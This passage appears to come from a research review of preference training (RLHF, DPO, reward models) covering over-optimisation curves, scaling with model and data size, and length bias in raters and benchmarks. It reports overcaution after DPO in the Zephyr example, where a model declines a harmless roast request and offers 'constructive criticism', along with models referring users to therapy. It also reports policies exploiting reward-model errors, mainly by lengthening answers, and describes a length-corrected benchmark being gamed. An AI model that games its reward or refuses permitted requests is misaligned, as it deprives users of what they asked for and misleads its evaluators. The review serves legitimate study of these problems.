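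Only Zheng's two rows come from human judges, and they differ by a factor of more than four. Preference training made LLaMA somewhat more helpful and far less likely to give a harmful answer, which again suggests that RLHF mainly prevents bad replies. Example refusals might have closed some of the harmlessness gap without preference training, since LIMA responded safely to most sensitive prompts after training on only 13 such examples.

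Preference training also had side effects, which varied by model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dong and colleagues' model rose from 74.2% to 79.8% after DPO. Pang and colleagues' Llama model also improved, from 47.5% to 52.5%, but their Mistral model fell from 38.5% to 30.5%. All three models gained 8 to 10 points on TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT and GPT-4 had also improved after RLHF. Dong and colleagues think the abilities behind such improvements came from pretraining and SFT, because those stages used far more data than their 60,000 preference prompts. They think DPO helped the model use those abilities.

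### The five rounds of Llama 2-Chat

Meta applied preference training on a much larger scale in its Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers set aside millions of example answers from public datasets because too many were repetitive or poor. They commissioned their own and found that tens of thousands of good ones were enough, which they likened to LIMA's result. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the paid writers'. Meta therefore stopped at 27,540 example answers and spent most of its labelling effort on comparisons, collecting about 1.4 million.

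For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns, so this data was closer to real chat than most public preference data at the time. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred the winner, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these marks in the reward model's loss:

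loss = − log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. If the reward gap is 1 and m is 0, the loss is 0.31. If m is 1, the loss is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have had to learn conflicting ways to score responses to prompts that the chat model should refuse.

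The chat model then went through five rounds of preference training as new comparisons arrived every week. In a typical round, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the chosen answers. Meta used only this method, which it called rejection sampling, until the fourth round, and after that it added PPO to it.

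In these early rounds, the model learned to reproduce example answers, as in SFT, but it had written the examples itself and a reward model had chosen them. If a model learned perfectly to write like the best of 10 of its own answers, the best of 10 from the new model would be as good as the best of 100 from the original. A third round would bring it to the best of 1,000, which is a KL divergence of about 5.9 by the formula given earlier. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also learned from selected answers, but people had to grade each one. A reward model can select from as many answers, over as many rounds, as the developer has the compute for, though mistakes in its scores also build up over the rounds.

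A model trained only on its own recent answers can lose abilities that those answers no longer show. The third version of Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier versions at rhyming lines in poems. Meta traced this to drawing training answers only from the previous round, and the problem went away after it added the best answers from all earlier rounds.

Llama 2-Chat is strong evidence that a well-funded developer found comparisons worth paying for, but it is a poor test of what they add because each round brought new prompts and better reward models along with new comparisons. The smaller chat models were also trained on a larger model's output, since Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter version and fine-tuned the others on its selected answers. The 7-billion-parameter chat model that Lin and colleagues nearly matched with a prompt had therefore been trained partly to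 imitate a model ten times its size.

### What rejected answers add

A pair of answers can teach more than the better answer alone, possibly because a single answer doesn't show which of its features made it good. If a rater chooses a reply that is warm, long and full of numbered points, SFT makes all three features more likely. When the rejected reply is also long and full of numbered points, the pair shows that warmth made the difference. DPO's loss reflects this by subtracting the change in the rejected reply's log-probability from the change in the chosen reply's. If both replies open with the same sentence, the change in that sentence's probability is the same for both and cancels out.

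To test the explanation, researchers can train one model on the pairs and another on only the preferred answers. Pang and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model that DPO started from | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| SFT on preferred answers only | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| SFT on preferred and rejected answers | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| DPO on pairs | 9.4% | 5.1% |

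For both base models, DPO did far better than SFT on the same preferred answers. With Llama 3 8B, SFT on those answers produced a much worse model than the one DPO started from.

The researchers caution that UltraFeedback was built for preference learning, so its preferred answers may be poor material for SFT. An answer can be better than the other one in its pair and still be mediocre, and a model that imitates mediocre answers becomes mediocre. The Llama result therefore shows that pairs can be useful even when their preferred answers aren't good enough to copy, but not that DPO would beat SFT on answers carefully written by experts. SFT on the preferred answers left the Mistral model about where it had started, which is a less dramatic result and probably a more typical one.

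Pang and colleagues' best method combines DPO and SFT. They ranked the pairs by the difference between the two answers' ratings, used DPO on the pairs with a clear difference, and then used SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. This raised Llama 3 8B's score to 14.4%. When two answers are nearly equal, the pair carries little information about what to avoid and DPO is prone to likelihood displacement, so training on only the better answer can be safer.

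They also varied how many pairs they moved from DPO to SFT. The score fell to 6.5% with 18,653 pairs moved, and to 3.8% with 30,653, about half the dataset. That is almost exactly the SFT model's starting score. This is better evidence for the value of rejected answers than the all-or-nothing comparison, because the score kept falling as they removed more rejected answers from the training data. The caveat about UltraFeedback's preferred answers still applies, since each step also added more SFT on them.

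They also ran DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating, so the "preferred" label was arbitrary. If DPO works by teaching the difference between better and worse answers, these pairs should not help. Llama 3 8B got slightly worse, scoring 2.7% after training on pairs of good answers and 2.9% after training on pairs of bad ones. But Mistral 7B rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with the good pairs and 3.3% with the bad, compared with 5.1% for DPO on the whole dataset. The standard errors for the Mistral models are about 0.4 to 0.9 points, so some of this may be noise. Part of Mistral's gain from DPO may also have had little to do with preferences.

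AlpacaFarm avoids the problem with UltraFeedback's answers, because its SFT model wrote both answers in every pair. One of its baselines continued SFT on the preferred answers alone. Another, called expert iteration, fine-tuned the model on the best of many answers according to a reward model, much as Meta did. Dubois and colleagues found PPO the most effective of the training methods they tried. Unlike those baselines, PPO can lower the probability of answers that score badly. It also differs in other ways, such as drawing fresh answers throughout training, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to learning from bad answers.

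Preference training can teach a model to avoid too much. *Zephyr* (2023), which describes an open chat model that did much to popularise DPO, shows how the model answered before and after DPO when a user asked it to roast them. The SFT version joked about the user's playlist, their cat's award for napping and the burnt chicken they had brought to a potluck. The DPO version offered "constructive criticism" and listed areas for improvement, such as creativity and communication skills. It had become more polite but less useful, much like Anthropic's models that referred mildly unhappy users to therapy. This single example shows that a general preference for considerate answers can override what a particular user wants, though not how often this happened.

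### Training on the model's own answers

Preference pairs may also help because the model can write both answers, so the labels apply to mistakes it actually makes. OpenAI had hinted at this advantage in its post on ChatGPT.

This advantage disappears when other models wrote the pairs, as is common in public datasets. The policy is then trained to prefer one answer over another when it would hardly ever write either. Even pairs that the policy did write go out of date as it changes. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 project in which the trained policy's answers had become, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable as they were under the starting model. Few of those answers would have appeared in comparisons that raters made at the start. Meta likewise reported that it collected new comparisons before every round because its reward models quickly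 lost accuracy on answers from a newer chat model.

Dong and colleagues tested this with an iterative version of DPO. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a new preference pair. The resulting model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for DPO on existing pairs. It also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.46 against 8.17 out of 10) and Arena-Hard (29.1% against 22.4%).

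The comparison changes more than who wrote the answers. Choosing the best and worst of several answers produces a wide gap between the two, and Pang and colleagues' results suggest that wide gaps are easier to learn from. Dong and colleagues also built the reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, because no other suitable version was available when they began. Meta had already put that model through preference training, so some of what Meta's raters liked could have reached the new policy through the reward model.

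When Dong and colleagues replaced this reward model with UltraRM-13B, the score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 20.7%, below the 22.5% from ordinary DPO, even though the policy was still learning from its own answers. On Arena-Hard the policy kept a small lead over ordinary DPO, 24.3% to 22.4%, and its answers were longer. Training on a model's own answers therefore gave no reliable gain without good enough scores, which can come from human raters or a strong reward model.

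The model must also be able to write some good answers before preference training starts. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a base model without SFT, its language ability deteriorated severely. Many of a base model's continuations aren't answers, so ranking them teaches it very little. In these experiments, the model needed to learn from example answers before preference training, even though example answers can also be used instead of preference training.

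### When writing beats judging

The third argument for comparisons is that judging is easier than writing, so raters can teach a model to do things they can't do themselves. Meta's check of 180 answers supports this. The SFT model already wrote about as well as the people Meta was paying, so more of their writing could add little, but they could still say which of the model's answers they preferred.

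Judging also gets harder as the answers get better. On Meta's helpfulness data, its reward model predicted raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, 60.9% when they had called it slightly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible, which is close to guessing. Raters also agreed with each other less on close pairs. A rater may need only seconds to choose a warm reply over a curt one, but choosing between two good explanations of a tax rule may depend on details few people would notice.

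An experiment from September 2026 suggests that when raters know more than the model, the answers they write can be more useful than their choices between answers. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to give answers to ethical and religious questions that were faithful to Islamic scholarship. Seven specialists spent about a year looking for questions that existing models answered badly. They wrote, edited or approved about 2,800 good answers and marked others as unacceptable, which yielded about 5,400 preference pairs.

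The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 3. The baseline used a large general collection of example answers and about 190,000 general preference pairs. The second version added the specialists' answers to the SFT stage, and the third added their preference pairs as well. Three senior specialists then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them:

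| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against added answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against added answers and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Added answers against added answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The specialists' example answers made a large difference, about 134 Elo points when ties and joint failures count as half a win for each side. Their preference pairs added about 25 more points, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Answer length doesn't explain this smaller gain, because answers averaged about 340 words both before and after preference training. Length may explain some of the larger gain, since the baseline's answers averaged only 152 words.

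All three models had general preference training, so the experiment measures only the value of 5,400 extra pairs, not that of the first 190,000. It could also have missed a real benefit, because the lead of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of between 6 and 11 points, depending on how independent the three judgments of each question are assumed to be. The assessors hardly agreed about which of the last two models was better on any given question. Their agreement score was 0.036, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

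The way the specialists made the pairs probably also reduced their value. In 91% of the pairs, a specialist wrote the preferred answer, and specialist-written answers were also the core of the new SFT data. By the time DPO began, the model had already trained on much of the preferred material, and only the rejected answers were new. Several different models had written the rejected answers, so many of them probably did not contain the trained model's own mistakes. Two of the three assessors also found questions that the model with added pairs got wrong and the model without them handled adequately, so the extra pairs may have made some answers worse.

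Even so, the example answers achieved their effect with very little data. They made up about one in 1,000 examples in the SFT stage, while the specialists' pairs made up about one in 36 pairs in the DPO stage. The reweighting formula suggests an explanation, since preference training can make a good answer more common only if the model already writes it occasionally. The specialists had looked for questions that models got wrong, often by missing a distinction between schools of thought or by treating a disputed view as settled. If a model almost never draws the right distinction, raters have few good answers to choose from, and someone has to write one. Meta's annotators did have good answers to choose from, because their model could already write them for everyday requests.

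The choice of preference pairs can decide whether DPO helps at all. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on Argilla-7k, its length-corrected win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.9%, even though they tried five learning rates and reported the best. Without the correction, the win rate rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. The same starting model had gained about 170 Elo points from UltraFeedback.

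## How the gain changes with model size and data, 2022 to 2026

Most of the models that researchers compared directly with and without preference training had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might gain more from the same training, or less, and the early evidence was mixed. OpenAI's larger summarising model gained more than its smaller one, while Anthropic's small and large chat models gained about the same. Both laboratories enlarged the reward model along with the policy, so neither experiment shows which of the two mattered. The amount and variety of preference data can also change the gain. Varying the policy size, the reward model size or the preference data while holding the other two fixed takes dozens of training runs, and paying people to judge every resulting model would be very expensive.

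### Over-optimisation and its curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a reward model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which stood in for ordinary reward models trained on human choices. They then improved a policy's answers using only a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of N answers, and scored the results with the gold model.

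Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which is over-optimisation. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, but a description of a tornado out of 100. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The larger set of answers was more likely to include a bad one that the proxy overrated.

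Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best of N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Both come from fitting the curves to data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

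For best of N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score, the peak gain is 1, at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4). Reaching it requires choosing from about 147 answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers reduces the gain, which falls to zero at d = 4. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.20, the peak gain rises to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

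For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

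Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but by less than the proxy score. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then makes answers longer than is helpful.

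The KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO, which has no separate reward model, and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline in quality.

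The curves measure how far a small reward model's scores diverge from those of the gold model, a larger model of the same family that stands in for human raters. Human judgments may diverge from both models sooner. On the sponge riddle, for example, the winning answer out of 30,000 was a long-winded definition of a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above "A sponge".

### Larger policies

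Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, with the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less. It didn't overfit to the reward model's errors any faster, since both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) examined the same question in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using GLM policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. This fall may be partly because a model that starts with a higher score has fewer mistakes left to correct.

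These figures are for reasoning, and the paper gives no such figures for chat. The reward model also learned from labels marking solutions to mathematics and programming problems as correct or incorrect, so it rewarded correctness as well as preferred responses.

Writing more answers to each training prompt helped the 9-billion-parameter policy, but not for long. Its average on five tests of reasoning and knowledge was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. The table shows the average afterwards:

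| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

On AlignBench, a chat test from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions, performance dropped sharply at 16 answers. More training prompts didn't help much either. As the policy worked through a collection of over 200,000 prompts, its reward kept rising, but its results on most reasoning tests soon flattened. Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. They relied on other researchers' results for pretraining, so their conclusion is a judgement about the shape of the curves and doesn't measure how much quality a given amount of computing adds at each stage.

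These results partly explain the early disagreement between laboratories. Larger policies gained less than small ones when the reward model stayed the same size, but gained as much or more when it grew with the policy, as it did at Anthropic and in OpenAI's work on summaries. A stronger policy probably needs a stronger reward model to gain as much.

InstructGPT doesn't fit this explanation. Its policies all shared one reward model, yet the largest gained far more on TruthfulQA than the smallest. Avoiding common misconceptions depends on factual knowledge, which larger policies have more of, so TruthfulQA may favour them in a way that a test of tone or clarity wouldn't. None of the experiments covered here measured how the gain in open conversation changes with policy size when the reward model is fixed and humans judge the responses.

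### More preference data

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and going through the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to begin beating chance, but then generally improved faster.

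Beyond that threshold, each doubling of the data brings a small and fairly steady gain in accuracy. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to Anthropic's helpfulness data, where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. OpenAI's figures for summaries were 1.1 points for data and 1.8 points for size, so the two laboratories' estimates are close for data but differ more than threefold for size. When Anthropic trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, no simple formula fitted the results, because accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that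 wrote the summaries.

Accuracy is only a step towards better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the answers themselves can improve with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of that many draws isn't far above average. If p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then

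gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the policy isn't allowed to move, and letting it move further is useless or harmful when there are too few comparisons to support it. Because the data term depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter when data is the limit.

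The formula assumes independent draws, which is a crude picture of language because a real reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to others. The researchers tested it by having a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The predicted shape still accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it fitted better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. However, the labels came from a model rather than people, and the researchers tested selecting and reweighting answers but not the reinforcement learning that developers use.

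Gao and colleagues also estimated the gain from collecting new comparisons during training, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. Their curve implies that if a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain rises by β × d × log k. In the earlier example with a peak gain of 1.36, five rounds would add 2.2. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

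Variety in the training data also matters. When Hou and colleagues trained reward models on mathematics, adding new questions helped more than adding the same number of solutions to existing questions, but they didn't run this test on chat.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found that better starting policies and more accurate reward models generally improved the results of RLHF, but past a certain quality, further improvements in either made no difference. They trained ten policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B, using different amounts of question-and-answer data from Stack Exchange, then ran RLHF on every combination and had GPT-4 grade the resulting models' answers.

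To find out why, the researchers took answers from two of the policies and asked people which they preferred. Their best reward model agreed with the people only about 60% of the time. Building the models from larger versions of Llama 2 didn't help, as agreement was 60.5% at 7 billion parameters, 60.7% at 13 billion and 60.4% at 70 billion. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because many of the answers were close in quality. Meta's reward model did about as poorly when raters saw only a slight difference. But inaccurate scores did cause some of the saturation. RLHF worked better when Lu and colleagues removed the fifth of prompts on which an automatic method found the reward model most likely to give the policy misleading scores. Removing a random fifth made no significant difference.

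### Larger reward models

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found in *Nemotron-Cascade* that enlarging the reward model can help, despite the saturation in *It Takes Two*. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on a set of 82,000 preference pairs, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each. The largest reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, an AI-judged test, with style control, a statistical correction for features such as length.

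The smallest reward model gave higher scores to longer answers. The policy trained with it scored much higher without style control than with style control, and its reward rose during training mainly because its answers got longer. Answer length stayed far more stable under the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse. The researchers used several techniques to keep it going. One of these, which limits extreme rewards, extended the useful part of training from 550 steps to 950. The policy's ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The differences are small and may be partly noise, but they are consistent with over-optimisation, in which extra training improves the style of the answers but not their substance. The 72-billion-parameter model needed none of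 these techniques.

Larger reward models are probably not much better than smaller ones at predicting people's tastes. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, compared preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models with more data got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, and the largest ones began to do well on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no trend with size.

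Gao and colleagues' curves fit this account. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for reward models of every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The early gains therefore required about the same KL divergence with any reward model, but continued for longer with a larger one. Together, these results suggest that increasing a reward model's size improves its resistance to exploitation more than its ability to tell better conversation from worse.

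They may also explain why *It Takes Two* and *Nemotron-Cascade* disagree. *It Takes Two* measured how often a reward model agreed with people about answers from policies that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* looked at the policy after hundreds of steps of training to increase the reward. Two reward models can agree with people equally often before this training and still differ greatly in how reliable they remain during it.

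Standard tests of reward models only partly capture this difference. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the four NVIDIA models scored from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest, a range that barely reflects the trouble with length. Wang and colleagues also tried starting from WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from 15 million preference pairs. It did better early in training than an ordinary model of the same size but finished slightly lower, at 94.1. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the error of its reward models falls smoothly and predictably as size and computing increase. A policy trained against them may not improve as smoothly.

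Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) showed in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. They trained policies to write stories, using generative reward models, which write a verdict on a pair of answers instead of scoring each one. Some reward models gave only the verdict, and others reasoned first. The ones that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the ones that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

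When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Verdict-only judges larger than the policy improved it further. The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict Reddit votes, and a check with another AI judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap.

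On AlignBench, Hou and colleagues found that their 9-billion-parameter reward model produced clearly better results than their 32-billion-parameter one. They suspect that scale doesn't help with learning human preferences and that the larger model learned the noise in its training data. Their result agrees with *WorldPM* on subjective preferences but conflicts with *Nemotron-Cascade*. Hou and colleagues report no correction for style, and NVIDIA's smallest reward model also looked better without one. Their smaller reward model may therefore have done better because it trained the policy toward a style that the test's judge scored highly. Nobody has rescored their chat results with style control to check this. So far, the evidence for using large reward models in conversation is good where training is long and length is controlled, and weak elsewhere.

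### How much model size a preference-training gain is worth

A natural way to compare preference training with scale is to ask how much larger a model without it would have to be to do as well. Three comparisons set a small preference-trained model against a larger one that had learned only from example answers:

| Study and test | Small model with preference training | Larger model without it | Difference in size |
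|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries preferred to the users' own | 61% | 43% | 10 times |
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries graded from 1 to 7 | 4.86 | 4.41 | 5 times |
| Wang and colleagues, ArenaHard | 91.0 | 76.9 | 1.75 times |

The small model won every time, so each figure in the last column is a lower limit that depends mostly on which large models the researchers had available. InstructGPT's hundredfold figure is also a lower limit, but its larger model had not been trained on example answers either. Bai and colleagues gave no figure for Anthropic's models.

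Getting an actual rate means extending the trend with size beyond the models tested. Suppose that quality rises by b for each unit of log N, where N is the number of parameters, and that preference training adds a constant c at every size. A model without preference training would then have to be

e^(c/b)

times as large to catch up. Because b is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer enormously. In the news experiment, preference training added 0.60 points to the small model. Making the model five times larger added 0.49 points when it had only worked examples in its prompt, and 0.15 when it had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. By the first trend, the gain was worth about a sevenfold increase in size, and by the second, more than a 600-fold increase.

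The NVIDIA figures are more recent but no more certain. If ArenaHard scores are read as win rates against a fixed opponent, preference training raised the 8-billion-parameter model by about 255 Elo points, from a score of 70.0 to 91.0. Without preference training, the 14-billion-parameter model was only 47 to 62 points ahead of its smaller counterparts, depending on which of two versions one uses. If that trend continued, a model would need to be 10 to 20 times larger to match the gain from preference training, but no one has tested this. The 91.0 also comes from the best checkpoint in the training run, so it slightly overstates the gain.

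Neither b nor c applies to other models. A larger model gains little over a smaller one when both imitate the same mediocre examples, and more when the examples let it use more of its knowledge. The gain from preference training shrinks if the policy grows and the reward model doesn't, and it can disappear if training goes on too long. Developers also rarely have to choose between a larger model and preference training, because they give their largest models preference training too.

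## When raters prefer answers that are not better, 2023 to 2026

Most of the gains from preference training in the earlier comparisons are gains in rater approval, which is usually a fair sign of quality. But raters also choose answers because they are longer, look more organised or agree with the rater's views, and a model trained on those choices can raise its win rate without giving more useful answers.

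### How much of the gain is length

Since the early experiments, answers had become longer after RLHF, and many researchers treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which had already learned from example answers, on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

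The researchers sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. If w is the share of all answers that fall into a bin, then

gain not due to length = sum over bins of w × (average reward after − average reward before)

On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 in total, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The table shows this as a share, along with win rates against the SFT model according to AI judges:

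| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is rough, because WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%.

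The fourth row is the more damaging result. Here Singhal and colleagues threw away the reward model and used

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A rule that only counts tokens did as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The differences of one or two points between the two rows are well within chance for 500 test prompts.

The last row suggests that the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer on average than the length-trained model's answers but did worse, so training towards a length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to fill the space with description. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Some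 of the gain from length may therefore be a real gain in detail, though it required no human preference data.

The reward models were the main source of the length bias. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model never learned to distinguish between the two answers in most training pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

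Balancing worked much better on Stack. The new reward model was still right 61.9% of the time. The policy trained against it wrote shorter answers (148 tokens on average) than the SFT model, yet beat the ordinary PPO model in 57% of comparisons. So preference data can teach a model more than length, at least when the data contain another difference that is easy to learn.

### Scores that correct for length and style

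The same bias affects the tests. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark's 805 instructions with different prompts. With no extra instruction, its win rate was 50%, because the opponent was the same model. The win rate was 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore moved the result by 313 Elo points, more than any gain from preference training in the earlier table of models with a shared base.

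Their correction fits a formula to the judge's decisions:

P(model beats opponent) = sigmoid(model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction)

The first term is the model's overall strength, and the last accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length difference, φ is how strongly the judge favors longer answers in comparisons with that model, and tanh reduces the effect of each additional increase in length. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three conditions ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a spread of 68 Elo points.

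The correction greatly changed the standing of some preference-trained models. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which also picked the best of 16 answers to each instruction, had a raw win rate of 34.9%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, had a raw win rate of 15.8%, about 180 Elo points lower. After correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

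Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places when AlpacaEval's ranking was corrected for answer length. Dubois and colleagues point out that this would be expected if developers had been tuning these models to AlpacaEval. The corrected ranking also agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's (a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94), though with only 38 models this could be chance. The Arena votes were not corrected for length, so AlpacaEval's AI judge probably favored long answers even more than human voters did.

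The DPO gains of 163 and 170 Elo points for Llama 3 8B in the earlier table are already corrected for length, so length alone can't explain them. The model trained on Argilla-7k improved only in the uncorrected scores, so it had probably learned little besides writing longer answers.

The corrected score can be gamed too. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters raises its score, because the formula treats the resulting losses as an effect of length and adjusts for them. In a test, this raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and an added safeguard lowered it only to 12.2%.

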